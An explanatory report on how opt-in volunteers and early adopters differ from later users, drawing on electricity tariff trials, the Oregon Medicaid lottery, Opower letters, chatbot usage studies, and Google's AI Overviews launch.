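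The researchers calculated from each household's past use how much it would save on the new tariffs without changing its habits, and these savings had almost no relation to enrollment. Among the households that declined critical peak pricing after the utility had enrolled them, 48% would have saved money on it. The researchers favor the explanation that working out the savings took more effort than they were worth, so most households didn't pay attention to the choice. They could not rule out that people trusted a well-regarded utility to choose for them. Under either explanation, staying enrolled is weak evidence that somebody wants the product.

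The difference between opt-in and default enrollment was large enough to change the decision about whether to offer the daily tariff. The researchers estimated that offering it to all customers for ten years would have lost the utility $0.5 million with opt-in enrollment and gained it $23 million with default enrollment. The critical peak tariff would have gained $8.4 million with opt-in enrollment and $55.4 million with default enrollment.

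### The Oregon health insurance lottery

In Sacramento, passive consumers responded in the same direction as volunteers, but less strongly. Evidence from health insurance suggests that late joiners can respond in the opposite direction.

In 2008, Oregon had a limited number of places in Medicaid, the US public insurance program for people on low incomes, so it opened a waitlist and drew names by lottery. The winners could apply for coverage. Economists compared winners with losers and found that insurance increased emergency room visits. Massachusetts came close to universal coverage after a 2006 reform, and studies there found that emergency room visits fell or did not change.

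Both results could be right if insurance affects different people differently. Insurance encourages emergency visits by making them cheaper for the patient, but it also pays for ordinary appointments that can prevent emergencies. Kowalski (2023), in *Reconciling Seemingly Contradictory Results from the Oregon Health Insurance Experiment and the Massachusetts Health Reform*, argues that the people who gained coverage through the Oregon lottery were "adversely selected", meaning likely to cost an insurer more, relative to winners who stayed uninsured. She estimates that insurance would have reduced emergency room visits among those uninsured winners. Massachusetts already insured a larger share of its people before its reform, so on this account the reform reached healthier people who were more reluctant to enroll, like the Oregon winners who stayed uninsured.

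A lottery gives economists some information about reluctant people because its winners don't all do the same thing. Suppose 10% of entrants get insurance even if they lose, perhaps through a new job, 30% get it only if they win, and 60% stay uninsured even if they win.

| Entrants | Share | Yearly visits without insurance | Yearly visits with insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insured even if they lose | 10% | Never observed | 1.6 |
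| Insured only if they win | 30% | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Uninsured even if they win | 60% | 1.1 | Never observed |

Uninsured winners all belong to the bottom row, and insured losers all belong to the top row. Because the draw is random, winners and losers have the same mix of entrants, so the economist can subtract these groups from the other averages to get the middle row. Insurance adds 0.2 visits a year for the people in that row, which is the effect the lottery measures.

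Filling in the missing figure in the bottom row requires an assumption. One option is to rank entrants by how readily they get insurance and assume that visits with insurance change linearly with rank. The midpoints of the three groups are at 5%, 25% and 70% of the ranking. Visits with insurance fall from 1.6 to 1.4 over the first 20 points, so the line reaches 0.95 at 70%. Insurance would then reduce visits by 0.15 a year for people who stayed uninsured. If visits with insurance instead leveled off at 1.4, insurance would increase visits by 0.3 a year for this group. The lottery data are equally consistent with both assumptions.

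Kowalski's explanation depends on this kind of extrapolation, first to the Oregon winners who stayed uninsured and then to another state. The second step has further problems. Massachusetts required most residents to have insurance and subsidized private plans for many of them, so the product and the circumstances differed as well as the people. The Massachusetts studies also had no lottery and compared periods or places instead, so their results are less certain than Oregon's. Kowalski shows that differences between early and late joiners could produce both findings, but she doesn't rule out the other causes.

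### Home energy reports and willing partners

Self-selection can also happen when organizations decide whether to take part. The American company Opower mails customers of electricity utilities a two-page letter that compares their energy use with that of 100 neighbors in similar houses and suggests ways to save. Utilities choose whether to buy the service, but their customers receive the letters by default. Only about 0.6% of customers cancel in the first year, so there is little self-selection among households.

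Opower withheld the letters from a random control group in nearly every program. *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (Allcott, 2015) uses results from 111 of these randomized trials, covering 8.6 million households and 58 utilities. Allcott tested how well the first ten trials, with about 508,000 households, predicted the next 101. Site selection bias is the error that arises when the places that adopt or test a program respond differently from the places where the results will be applied.

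The letters reduced electricity use by about 1.7% on average in the first ten trials and by 1.26% in the others. Allcott tried to correct for the difference using what he knew about the households, but reweighting left the forecast 0.41 percentage points too high. A second method, which adjusted for how strongly different kinds of household had responded, was off by 0.66 points. It predicted larger savings at later sites because homes with electric heating were more common there and had saved more in the early trials. Across the 101 later sites, the forecasts were not correlated with the actual results.

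These errors amount to between a third and a half of the true effect. In a national program, they would have overstated first-year savings by $560 million to $920 million. The letter barely differed between sites, so changes to it are unlikely to have caused the errors.

Willing partners were favorable sites for several reasons. Utilities with richer and more environmentally minded customers were more likely to buy the service, and those customers also saved more once they got the letters. Utilities also tended to begin with their heaviest users, who had the most to save, and add others later. On average, each new trial at a utility saved 0.09 percentage points less than the one before. For-profit utilities mostly waited until others had shown that the letters worked. Customers of for-profit utilities also responded less, perhaps because they gave less attention to messages from the company.

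Little of this bias came from deliberately picking the most promising utilities. Opower's founders talked to 50 to 100 utilities to sign the first ten, and worked with whoever agreed. According to Allcott, neither side knew much about how the effect would vary. Some factors also worked against the bias. For example, larger utilities were more likely to join but seemed to have smaller effects.

The utility characteristics that Allcott could measure explained just under a third of the decline from earlier to later trials. A company using such characteristics to correct for its partners' willingness would therefore have missed most of the decline, even with far more sites than a typical pilot has.

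Allcott describes the same pattern in medicine. Two large trials of an operation on an artery in the neck admitted only experienced hospitals and surgeons whose patients had rarely died. After the trials found the operation fairly effective, its use nearly doubled. Death rates were significantly higher at hospitals outside the trials, where some patients might have done better with drugs. A complicated AI product may have a similar problem, because the firms able to run a pilot well probably have better data and more skilled staff than most later customers.

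### Drawing lots from a waitlist

A company with more applicants than places can copy Oregon's lottery by admitting a random draw from its waitlist and comparing the winners with the people still waiting. Any difference beyond chance is the effect of offering access. The comparison holds even if some winners ignore the invitation, as long as the company still counts them as winners. Dropping them would bring back self-selection, because only the winners who chose to accept would remain.

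This estimate is sound for applicants but doesn't establish anything certain about anyone else. The invented email service from earlier had 280,000 applicants among ten million users. If it drew names at random and every winner reported back, it would find 74% approval, compared with 48% among all users. Because applicants are only 2.8% of users, the lottery result alone is consistent with approval anywhere between 2% and 99% among all users.

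Comparing early with late applicants can hint at whether people who never applied would like the product more or less. If 78% of first-week applicants like the assistant but only 65% of tenth-week applicants do, and eagerness explains the difference, people who never applied would probably like it even less. The company should admit people from both groups on the same day, since the late group would otherwise also get a newer version of the product. It can also record how many reminders each person needed. In Sacramento, the utility could have compared households that joined after a letter with those that joined only after weeks of telephone calls.

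Such a trend can mislead because late applicants may have heard of the product from a viral post or a news story about its failures, and may have little in common with people who still haven't applied. Trends can also change. Opower's first 11 trials all had effects of at least 1.34%, but the 46 that began after January 2012 averaged only 1.05%. Allcott found that forecasts based on trials in their actual order stayed less accurate than those based on randomly chosen sites until nearly all 111 were included. Adjusting the forecast for utilities' characteristics was unreliable with fewer than about 25 trials.

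For partner sites, he recommends choosing at random where possible, or trying harder to recruit reluctant ones. Randomizing the order of willing partners would help with timing but would still leave out the unwilling ones. Sacramento's solution is the most informative. Its critical peak trial assigned just 846 households to the default-on group, fewer than a tenth as many as it invited to opt in, and that was enough to show how much volunteers differed from other households.

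### AI trials so far

There seems to be no published trial that randomly assigned people either to get an AI product by default or to choose whether to opt in. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) describes related trials at an online retailer, the largest with up to 13 million subjects, that compared existing workflows with versions that added generative AI. These trials can show how adding AI affects sales, but not how inaccurate a prediction based on volunteers would have been.

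*Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a trial that randomly gave customer service workers at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba access to an AI assistant. Workers chose in each chat whether to follow its suggestions, and use varied widely between them. The researchers therefore estimated the effect of access separately from the effect of use, as Fowlie and colleagues did with invitations and enrollment. A company that reports only the effect of use would overstate what a rollout achieves if many people ignore the feature.

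One experiment suggests that self-selection sometimes matters little. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) reports a test in which some participants could accept or decline AI help with creative work and others had to use it. The researchers mixed work made with compulsory help and work made without AI, in the same proportions as people had accepted and declined help when given the choice. The mixture was about as varied as the work of the group that had a choice. This is reassuring about one outcome in small creative tasks, but people who opt in could still differ from others in how much they trust the help or how long they keep using it.

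British government trials of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office software, involved self-selection by both organizations and individuals. The UK Government's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* lists the organizations that agreed to join the cross-government trial, each committing to at least 1,000 licenses. Like Opower's first utilities, they were willing partners. In late 2024 the UK's Department for Business and Trade (2025) gave 1,000 licenses to its own staff, about 70% of them to volunteers and the rest to randomly selected people. Comparing these groups would come close to testing opt-in against default-on, because the random group includes people who would not have asked for a license. Pooling them would give an average dominated by volunteers. Even the random group's data can be self-selected, since only 32% of participants filled in the diaries that recorded their use,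 according to Civil Service World's *Copilot*.

The sizes of the gaps in Sacramento, Oregon and the Opower trials don't carry over to AI products. A household on a new electricity tariff pays the new price whether or not it notices, while someone with a new chatbot button can ignore it. Other AI features are harder to avoid, such as an answer placed above search results. The experiments also measured fairly simple outcomes, such as meter readings, for products that changed far less than an AI product does. They are least useful for forecasting abuse, because nobody gained from attacking an electricity tariff or a letter comparing a household's energy use with its neighbors'.

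## Usage records: how early chatbot users differ from later ones

Without a randomized trial of a default-on AI product, the best evidence on how early users differ from later ones comes from chatbot companies' logs, which record when people use a chatbot and what they ask for. Researchers with access to logs from OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic have compared cohorts, groups of users who started at about the same time. Early chatbot users resemble preview testers in that they sought out an unfamiliar product. OpenAI called ChatGPT a "research preview" when it released the chatbot to the public on November 30, 2022.

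Early users may behave differently from later ones because they were different from the start, because they improved with practice, or because the dissatisfied among them left. A company needs to know which explanation is right, since later users will eventually catch up if practice explains the gap, but not if the early users were always different.

### ChatGPT's changing users

Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, used OpenAI's records for its consumer plans to estimate the gender balance of users. They compared the first names on about 1.1 million randomly chosen accounts with public lists of typically masculine and feminine names, excluding names they could not classify. About 80% of weekly active users had typically masculine names in the first few months, compared with 48% by June 2025. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* gives a figure of 63%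 for January 2024. A company that used the first months to predict its later users would have expected about four men for every woman.

The researchers also had a language model label one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations held between May 2024 and June 2025. Messages unrelated to paid work rose from 53% of the total in June 2024 to 73% a year later. Work messages more than tripled over that year, but other messages grew eightfold.

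Chatterji and colleagues conclude that the shift toward non-work messages came mainly from changes within cohorts. The non-work share rose within every cohort, and among people who had joined by mid-2024 it stayed very close to the share among all users. Each successive cohort also sent a larger share of non-work messages than the one before, but this explains only a small part of the shift. So a company that had studied its existing users in mid-2024 would have mispredicted what those same cohorts did a year later.

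A cohort's figures can change even if nobody's habits do, because they cover only the members who are still sending messages. If people who use ChatGPT for work leave, the cohort looks more casual. Some work probably did leave the sample. Requests for technical help fell from 12% of messages to about 5% in a year, and the researchers suggest that programmers may have moved to coding tools outside ChatGPT. The data also leave out ChatGPT's business and education plans, users who weren't logged in, people who gave their age as under 18, and anyone who had refused to let OpenAI train models on their messages. That last exclusion probably removes many of the most privacy-conscious users.

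Some changes in use followed product changes. The share of messages involving images and other media rose from 2% to just over 7%, with a large spike in April 2025 after OpenAI released new image-generation features. Studies of users in 2024 could not have measured demand for these features because those users did not have them yet.

Satisfaction with ChatGPT also varies by task. The researchers used a language model to judge whether a user's next message expressed satisfaction. Technical help had 2.7 good interactions for every bad one, while self-expression, which includes small talk and personal reflection, had more than seven. The overall ratio rose from about three in late 2024 to more than four by July 2025, and some of that increase may be due to the changing mix of tasks.

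People who signed up earlier have also consistently sent more messages per active user than people who signed up later. A company that estimated server load per person from the early cohorts would therefore have overestimated it for newcomers, at least at first. But usage per active user grew within every cohort, which the researchers attribute to better models and to people slowly discovering new uses. An estimate based on the early cohorts' first months would have been too low for those same cohorts later.

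These trends appear to have continued into 2026. OpenAI (2026) reported that in the first quarter a broader mix of people was using ChatGPT, and that the balance between work and other uses on consumer accounts was changing in line with past trends.

### Copilot users who barely changed

Following individuals is the most direct way to find out whether people change with practice. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) followed users of the English-language interface of Bing Copilot, Microsoft's chatbot, through their conversations. The data covered January to September 2024 but did not mark anyone's first conversation, so they removed everyone who had used Copilot before April and assumed the remaining users were new.

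They then drew two samples. One contained about 1,000 random conversations from each day between April and September, which showed how overall Copilot use was changing. The other contained every conversation from 11,905 people. They chose about 250 people for each number of days of Copilot use, from one day up to 50 or more, because a simple random sample would have included very few heavy users. A language model labeled each conversation by purpose, by topic and by whether the user's task was completed.

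Over six months, simple factual lookups fell from 62.4% of all Copilot conversations in the first ten days to 49.2% in the last ten. More complex information gathering rose from 12.7% to 19.2%, and writing or editing text rose from 6.1% to 11.6%. Requests that only named a website the user wanted to visit fell from 5.3% to 1.7%. These totals alone don't establish that people were learning to use Copilot for harder tasks.

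Individual users' records mostly contradict this. Hicke and Tomlinson divided each person's active days into four equal parts and compared the first part with the last. Messages became 6–10% more complex, measured by sentence length, and the share of completed tasks rose 0–2%. The same measures changed about three times as much across Copilot use as a whole, and differed about ten times as much between light and heavy users.

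New users account for most of the discrepancy. Hicke and Tomlinson looked separately at people who had used Copilot on only one to four days, which left little time to learn, and grouped them by when they started. Those who started later already behaved the way Copilot users as a whole were coming to behave.

Power users, who used Copilot on 26 or more days, sent more complex messages and did more professional and creative work than people who used it on ten days or fewer. They did so from near the beginning of their records. If a preview attracts mostly power users, the company should not expect ordinary users to behave like them after a few months of practice.

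Most people's use of Copilot narrowed over time, with the number of different purposes and topics per person falling by roughly 10–30% between the first and last parts of their records. Hicke and Tomlinson cite a study by Zhu and colleagues, which found that people's ways of phrasing requests settle within their first three to five conversations. *Principal Trait Analysis* (2026) similarly found that most habits of students who used a chatbot for seven course assignments stayed about the same over a semester, although the students gave somewhat more context and broke their questions into slightly smaller parts. The pattern was similar for students in two successive semesters.

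These results cover only six months, and averages could hide people who changed in opposite directions. The measure of task completion is also weak. When the two researchers independently labeled 300 conversations from another dataset, they agreed on only 62% of them, and the language model's labels mostly seemed to reflect whether the user had a concrete task at all, which someone who only types "Hi" does not. The finding that individuals changed little is more reliable for sentence length, which can be measured without judgment.

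Power users also distort totals that count conversations instead of people. If 90 people have two conversations a week each and ten people have 50 each, the ten heavy users account for 500 of the 680 conversations, or 74%. A report on "what users do" would then mostly describe a tenth of them. Hicke and Tomlinson avoided this in their comparisons of light and heavy users by calculating an average for each person first. An estimated 73% of ChatGPT messages are unrelated to work, but that does not mean that 73% of people use it that way.

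### WildChat and the people who agreed to share

WildChat is a public collection of chatbot conversations. Its creators offered free access to OpenAI's GPT models through Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, to anyone who agreed to share their conversations. Hicke and Tomlinson compared these opt-in users with Copilot's users.

The researchers had no accounts to follow, so they treated each internet address as a person. This is unreliable because several people can share an address and one person can use several. They also discarded data from September 2024 onward, when automated use surged. Across the full dataset, 39% of conversations began with a block of text that appeared at least 100 times, such as an instruction to write prompts for an image generator.

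The table gives the share of conversations on selected topics. Light users were active on one to ten days and heavy users on 26 or more.

| Topic | Copilot, light users | Copilot, heavy users | WildChat, light users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 5.1% | 8.9% | 14.5% |
| Creative writing | 3.5% | 6.4% | 21.6% |
| Computers and electronics | 9.5% | 5.6% | 2.9% |
| Home and car | 4.9% | 2.6% | 1.2% |
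| Travel | 3.2% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| Shopping | 1.7% | 0.9% | 0.6% |

Even WildChat's light users wrote fiction about six times as often as Copilot's light users and programmed nearly three times as often, but asked about travel only about a fifth as often. Hicke and Tomlinson also compared the whole mix of topics using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and rises as they differ. WildChat's topics were closer to those of Copilot's heavy users (0.19) than to those of its light users (0.28), and so were its users' purposes (0.26 and 0.34).

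WildChat's users were most like Copilot's power users, but the two groups differed. Copilot's heavy users spent 6.4% of their conversations on creative writing, less than a third of the share among WildChat's light users. A company that tried to correct WildChat by giving its light users more weight would make some of the errors worse, because WildChat's heavy users had a lower share of creative writing (14.9%) than its light users. Companies can easily record how often people use a product, but frequency of use did not capture what made WildChat's users unusual.

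The opt-in gate is unlikely to explain the whole difference. Copilot was part of a search engine, where people type website names or ask quick questions, while a page on Hugging Face mostly attracts people who already follow AI. The WildChat data also start a year earlier and include languages other than English. The table therefore shows the combined effect of the gate, where people found the chatbot, and the product's design. A preview on a separate website for experimental features would combine these differences similarly.

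WildChat is still useful because its users agreed to make their conversations public, so researchers can read them and have used them to build tests for language models and to train them. Chatterji and colleagues used WildChat to check their automatic labels against human judgment, since nobody on their team read users' messages. Anthropic checked some of its own labels on a small set of conversations in which users had sent feedback, which gave staff permission to read them. Both teams therefore tested their labels on volunteers before applying them to everyone. A label that works well on a volunteer's detailed programming request could work less well on a two-word question from someone who would never have volunteered.

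### Claude's long-standing users

Anthropic's Economic Index is a series of reports on how people use its chatbot, Claude. *Economic primitives* (Anthropic, 2026) analyzes a million conversations from one week in November 2025, and *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026) analyzes a million from one week in February 2026. For both reports, Anthropic had Claude read and label the conversations.

Personal use rose from 35% of conversations in November to 42% in February, while coursework fell from 19% to 12%, leaving work almost unchanged at about 46%. Anthropic attributes some of the fall in coursework to school holidays. If the ratio of personal to work conversations had stayed the same, the fall in coursework alone would have raised the personal share to about 38%. Anthropic says a rise in sign-ups from around February also brought in more casual users, which may explain much of the remaining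 increase in personal use.

Tasks also became slightly simpler. Anthropic's estimate of the schooling needed to understand a request fell from an average of 12.2 years to 11.9. People who had signed up a year earlier used Claude for personal matters in 38% of their conversations, compared with 44% for the newest users. The tasks with the longest-standing users included AI research and startup fundraising, while those with the newest users included writing haikus and checking sports scores.

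Anthropic also asked Claude to judge whether each conversation had succeeded, and compared people who had signed up at least six months earlier with everyone else. The longer-standing users' conversations succeeded about 5 percentage points more often. Part of that gap came from the tasks they chose, since it shrank to about 3 points when Anthropic compared the groups within the same narrow tasks, such as valuing a particular company. The gap was about 4 points after Anthropic also adjusted for the model people used, their country and whether the conversation was for work, coursework or personal use.

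These adjustments cover features of the conversation, not of the person. Two people who ask Claude to value a company may differ in how much they know about finance, how patient they are and how well they explain what they want, and long-standing users could have been ahead in all three before they signed up. Success is also hard to measure, because a transcript rarely shows whether the code worked or the advice was right, and Anthropic claims only that its labels are accurate in direction. If Claude's judgments of success work like the labels in the Copilot study, some of the gap may reflect only clearer requests.

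### Learning, selection and dropout

Anthropic suggests that long-standing users may have learned to use Claude better, but it acknowledges two other explanations. Early users may have differed from later ones before they signed up, or people who got poor results may have stopped using Claude, leaving those it suited. Anthropic did not observe people who had left.

All three explanations can produce the same gap. Suppose people who joined a chatbot a year ago now succeed in 70% of their conversations and new users succeed in 65%. Dropout could produce this gap if half of the early joiners succeeded 70% of the time, the other half succeeded 60% of the time, and everyone in the second half has left.

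| Explanation | All early joiners, first month | Those who stayed, first month | Those who stayed, today | New joiners, today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | 65% | 65% | 70% | 65% |
| Selection at entry | 70% | 70% | 70% | 65% |
| Dropout | 65% | 70% | 70% | 65% |

A snapshot like Anthropic's provides data for only the last two columns, which are the same in every row. The first two columns distinguish the explanations, but a company can fill them in only if it kept records from every user's first month, including users who later left.

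Each explanation leads to a different forecast. If practice explains the gap, new users after a mass rollout will start at 65% and reach 70% within a year. If early users already differed when they joined, later users will stay at 65%. If dropout explains it, a company that looks only at its remaining preview users will see 70% and miss the people who left because the product worked badly for them. This mistake matters more for a default-on feature, because people who dislike it may keep seeing it, and their bad experiences stay in the average.

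Hicke and Tomlinson had the records for the second and third columns, and their results favor selection over learning. People changed little, and heavy users differed from light ones early in their records. Dropout can't explain why each person changed so little, although it could affect who became a heavy user. The evidence is weaker for Claude because their categories are broad. A person could get much better at guiding a chatbot through a financial analysis while writing sentences of the same length about the same topics.

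If a company releases a better model partway through a study that follows people over time, the improvement will look like users learning. Anthropic's snapshot avoids this because both groups used Claude in the same week. But the date someone joined and the date they are using the product together determine their length of experience. An analyst therefore cannot vary one of these three while holding the other two fixed, and has to assume something about at least one of them. A random draw from a waitlist helps, because people who get access on different dates should otherwise be alike.

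Researchers can observe selection at entry more directly if they have records from before people adopted the product. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (Blank, Schubert and Zhang, 2026) uses data on more than 200,000 US households whose browsing the research company Comscore tracked on home computers between 2021 and 2024. The paper scores each household on how much of its 2021 browsing was on websites that a chatbot could partly replace. Households with a score one standard deviation higher were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have used ChatGPT by December 2024. Their browsing already differed before ChatGPT was released, so using it could not have caused that difference.

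The study excludes phones, where people may use chatbots differently. Comscore also recruited its households by offering incentives such as free software, so the panel is itself an opt-in sample.

### Why later users differed in opposite directions

Later Copilot users brought more complex tasks than earlier ones and looked more like power users, while later ChatGPT and Claude users brought more everyday tasks. A company that assumed its later users would be less sophisticated would have been wrong about Copilot.

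The products' starting points may explain this. In April 2024, more than 60% of Copilot conversations were simple lookups, as one would expect from a chatbot inside a search engine, so there was little room for later users to bring simpler tasks. ChatGPT and Claude were separate products whose early users, judging by the records, were more often programmers and other professionals, which left far more room for everyday use to grow. Between July 2024 and July 2025, the share of ChatGPT messages seeking information rose from 14% to 24%, while the share for writing fell from 36% to 24%. None of these studies tested this explanation, and Microsoft may also have changed how people reached Copilot during those months.

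The studies also differ on where the change came from. At Copilot it came from new users, while most of ChatGPT's shift away from work came from changes within cohorts. Some of the difference could come from the methods, since Hicke and Tomlinson compared individuals with themselves and Chatterji and colleagues compared cohorts, whose membership changes as people leave. The difference could also be real, because the ChatGPT data cover more than a year, in which OpenAI released several new models and features, and habits that hold for six months may not hold for longer.

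A company can judge which way its preview is skewed by checking who joined and what they were doing before. A waitlist announced on a developers' forum will probably attract people who want to write code, so the company should expect later users to bring simpler tasks. A button in an existing search engine will attract people who want quick answers, so later users could bring more complex tasks.

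Even the latest users in these records chose to use a chatbot. The gender gap among ChatGPT users closed, but Blank and colleagues found that richer and younger households adopted ChatGPT faster than poorer and older ones, and that these gaps were still widening in 2024. A default-on feature in a search engine or email service also reaches households that had not adopted a chatbot by then and so do not appear in the logs of ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude.

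## Case report: Google Search Labs and the launch of AI Overviews

AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above Google's search results, reached many people who had never chosen to use a chatbot. Google tested them with volunteers for about a year and on a small share of ordinary searches for nearly two months. In May 2024 it turned them on by default across the US. About a week later, people were sharing answers with advice to eat rocks and put glue on pizza. The preview seems to have predicted the mass rollout badly, but the test on ordinary searches makes it harder to blame the use of volunteers.

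### A year with volunteers

Google opened sign-up for Search Labs on May 10, 2023, with "limited spots" (Venkataraman, 2023, *Test out Google features and products in Labs*). The main experiment was the Search Generative Experience (SGE), which added an AI-written overview and suggested follow-up questions to the results page. Only people in the US could join the waitlist, and SGE worked only in English, according to Search Engine Land's *How to sign up for the new Google Search generative experience*. The first people got in on May 25. Android Police described the queue as first-come, first-served, except that subscribers to Google One Premium, a paid storage plan, and "Pixel Superfans", a community of enthusiasts for Google's phones, had priority. The admission rules therefore favored people who already liked Google's products, in a pool already limited to people interested enough to apply.

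In August 2023, Google extended SGE to India and Japan, again for volunteers only, and published some early findings. 9to5Google's *Google says SGE is most liked by the youths* reported that satisfaction was highest among people aged 18 to 24, who enjoyed asking conversational follow-up questions. Users overall were asking longer questions in full sentences. Later that year, Google opened SGE to Americans aged 13 to 17, citing the 18-to-24 group's enthusiasm.

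The age finding compares young and older volunteers. If older people were less likely to apply, those who did were probably unusually keen for their age, and the satisfaction gap between young and old could be wider among the public than it was in Labs. The finding about longer questions has held up better by Google's account, since the company also reported longer and more complex questions after the launch. It has not published the data behind either claim.

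The Labs preview also showed that SGE could appear to endorse a false or offensive premise in a question, even when the web pages it drew on were reliable. Google acknowledged this in *How we're responsibly expanding access to generative AI in Search* and was releasing an update to help the model detect such questions. "How many rocks should I eat?" has a false premise, so Google knew about this kind of failure the year before AI Overviews' answer to it became famous.

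### Ordinary searchers, selected questions

On March 22, 2024, Google began showing AI overviews to some Americans who had not joined Search Labs. Schwartz reported in *Google starts testing AI overviews from SGE in main Google search interface* that Google wanted to learn how "a more general population" would find the technology helpful.

In the test, Google still showed overviews only for a "subset of queries", starting with those for which it thought AI would be especially helpful and had high confidence in the quality of the answers. Its example was how to get marks off painted walls, where a good answer might draw on several websites. Google also tried several versions of the feature, some of which might never launch, so part of the traffic went to versions other than the eventual product.

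Meng's identity applies to searches as well as to people. If a company wants to know how often its overviews will be wrong, the target population is every search that will produce one after launch. Choosing searches where the answers are probably good creates a correlation between being in the test and being correct, even if the testers are a perfect cross-section of the country. The test would have been a fair guide if Google had launched overviews for the same kinds of question. But the launched system answered a question about eating rocks, so it was responding to some searches where confidence should have been low.

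The test did produce one kind of feedback that was hard to get in Labs, where volunteers who disliked the feature could turn it off. By March 28, people who had never opted in to SGE were complaining about overviews in Google's web search forums, according to Search Engine Roundtable.

### Glue, rocks and missing web pages

Google announced the US launch on May 14, 2024. The strange answers spread about a week later, and on May 30 the company published an explanation. Google had red-teamed the feature (had testers try to make it fail), evaluated samples of typical queries, and run tests on a share of live traffic. The company argued that this testing was not quite like having millions of people use the feature "with many novel searches", and that some of the new searches seemed designed to produce errors.

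Hardly anyone had asked Google how many rocks to eat before screenshots of its answer went viral. Few web pages address the question seriously, which makes it an example of what Google calls a data void, a topic on which little reliable material exists. A company that makes geological software had republished a satirical article about the question on its website. Peters, in *Google's AI results are showing up less frequently, a study found*, traced the joke to what appeared to be an article in The Onion.

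The failure followed from how the feature works. Google's search system finds relevant pages, and a language model summarizes them. To keep the model from making things up, Google relies on the summary being supported by those pages. That safeguard worked as designed here, since the overview accurately summarized one of the only relevant pages, but the system had no good way to detect that the page was a joke. A reader who saw an ordinary link to it might have worked that out from the headline or the website.

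The glue suggestion came from a discussion forum, apparently Reddit. Forums often have useful first-hand advice, but they also contain sarcasm. Google admitted that the model had misread a page in a small number of other cases. It also warned that many of the circulating screenshots were fake, including some that showed dangerous advice about depression or smoking during pregnancy.

Google made more than a dozen changes. It improved its detection of nonsensical questions, limited the use of satire, and reduced its reliance on user-written content that could mislead people. It also restricted overviews on questions where they had not been helpful and tightened the rules for health topics. These changes targeted groups of questions instead of individual errors, so they could also cover questions that nobody had asked yet.

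### One in seven million

As evidence that serious problems were rare, Google reported that it had found a violation of its content policies on fewer than one in every 7 million unique queries that produced an overview. That figure counts only policy violations, so it is much narrower than an overall failure rate.

A policy violation is an answer that is potentially harmful, obscene or otherwise against Google's rules. An answer with a wrong date or a misreading of a web page doesn't count. Google claimed that AI Overviews were about as accurate overall as featured snippets, the short extracts from web pages that it had long shown above its results, but it published no accuracy rate for either.

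The figure also counts distinct queries, not the number of times people saw an answer. If overviews had appeared on 700 million distinct queries, there could have been up to 100 violations. One of those answers might have reached one person and another a million, but each would count once. The figure also includes only the violations Google found, which depends on how it looked. These limits don't make the figure wrong, but a company can't use it to judge whether ordinary users will get good answers.

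### How often the overviews appeared

The product also changed between Labs and launch. BrightEdge, which sells software for improving websites' search rankings, had been tracking SGE since late 2023. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Overviews Shows For Only 15% Queries, Down From 84%* (2024) reported the company's estimate that the share of queries with an overview had fallen from 84% to under 15%. BrightEdge dated the start of the decline to mid-April, a month before the launch, so the cut was not simply a reaction to the overviews that suggested eating rocks and putting glue on pizza. 9to5Google also noticed at launch that overviews seemed to appear less often than during the SGE experiment.

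The share of queries that showed an AI Overview kept falling after the launch, dropping from 11% to 7% in June, according to BrightEdge figures in Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews only show for 7% of queries, a new low*. That month, Reddit lost about 86% of its citations in overviews and Quora lost nearly all of its citations. These losses fit Google's promise to rely less on user-written content.

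In June Google said that BrightEdge's numbers did not match what it saw internally, but declined to share how often overviews appeared, according to Tom's Guide's *It looks like Google is backpedalling on AI Overviews in Search results*. In July a Google spokesperson told The Verge that BrightEdge appeared to have mixed people who had opted in to extra overviews through Search Labs with people who had not, and that those who had opted in saw overviews on more searches. BrightEdge's founder, Jim Yu, replied that the firm tracked only people who had opted in.

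If Yu is right, BrightEdge's figures describe opted-in accounts throughout, so a changing mix of users cannot explain the decline. Google said those accounts saw more overviews than everyone else after the launch, so the share among the general public would have been even lower than BrightEdge's estimate. According to Near Media's *Monopoly Remedy, AIOs Down Again, More Google Revelations*, other trackers also showed a fall from 80–90% to below 15%. They could share the same weaknesses, though, and search marketers tend to track the terms that matter to their clients, which may not resemble what the public types.

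The size of the fall is therefore uncertain, but its direction is fairly clear, since volunteers in Labs saw an overview on most of their searches and the public saw one on a small share. According to Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025), the company used Labs to learn where generative AI could be most helpful. That is a good use for a preview, but the Labs satisfaction scores were for a product that Google then changed substantially.

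The SGE feature that young volunteers praised most, a chat-like mode for follow-up questions, may not have carried over to AI Overviews. In 2025, Google listed follow-up questions among the capabilities that set its newer AI Mode apart from AI Overviews.

### Was selection bias to blame?

| | In Search Labs | At the US launch | What the change could explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Volunteers, with priority for paying subscribers and Pixel fans | People using Google Search in the US, whether or not they had asked for overviews | Different satisfaction and different everyday questions |
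| Product | Overviews on 84% of queries tracked by BrightEdge, plus a chat-like mode | Overviews on under 15% of the queries it tracked | Fewer weak answers, since Google aimed to show overviews only where it was confident |
| Circumstances | An experiment that people could switch off | A default feature, viral screenshots and people hunting for errors | Absurd questions and much greater attention to each mistake |

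The rocks answer resulted mostly from the circumstances of the launch. Hardly anyone in the country had asked the question before, so a random sample of Americans using the feature in April 2024 would probably not have asked it either. People started asking because the launch had made Google's mistakes entertaining. Google had also cut the number of searches that produced an overview, which should have made bad answers rarer.

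The March test strengthens this conclusion. If the main problem had been that Labs volunteers asked unusually sensible questions, showing overviews to people who had never volunteered should have exposed it. However, the test is limited evidence, because it covered only certain questions and a small slice of traffic can miss rare ones. Google also did not publish the results or say how it chose the traffic, although companies usually choose it at random.

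The glue answer is harder to classify. Someone whose cheese keeps sliding off a pizza could easily ask Google for help sincerely, and if so, testing more everyday questions might have caught the mistake. Google's testers could have missed it because it was rare, because the March test excluded questions of that kind, or because volunteers saw a similar answer, laughed and did not report it.

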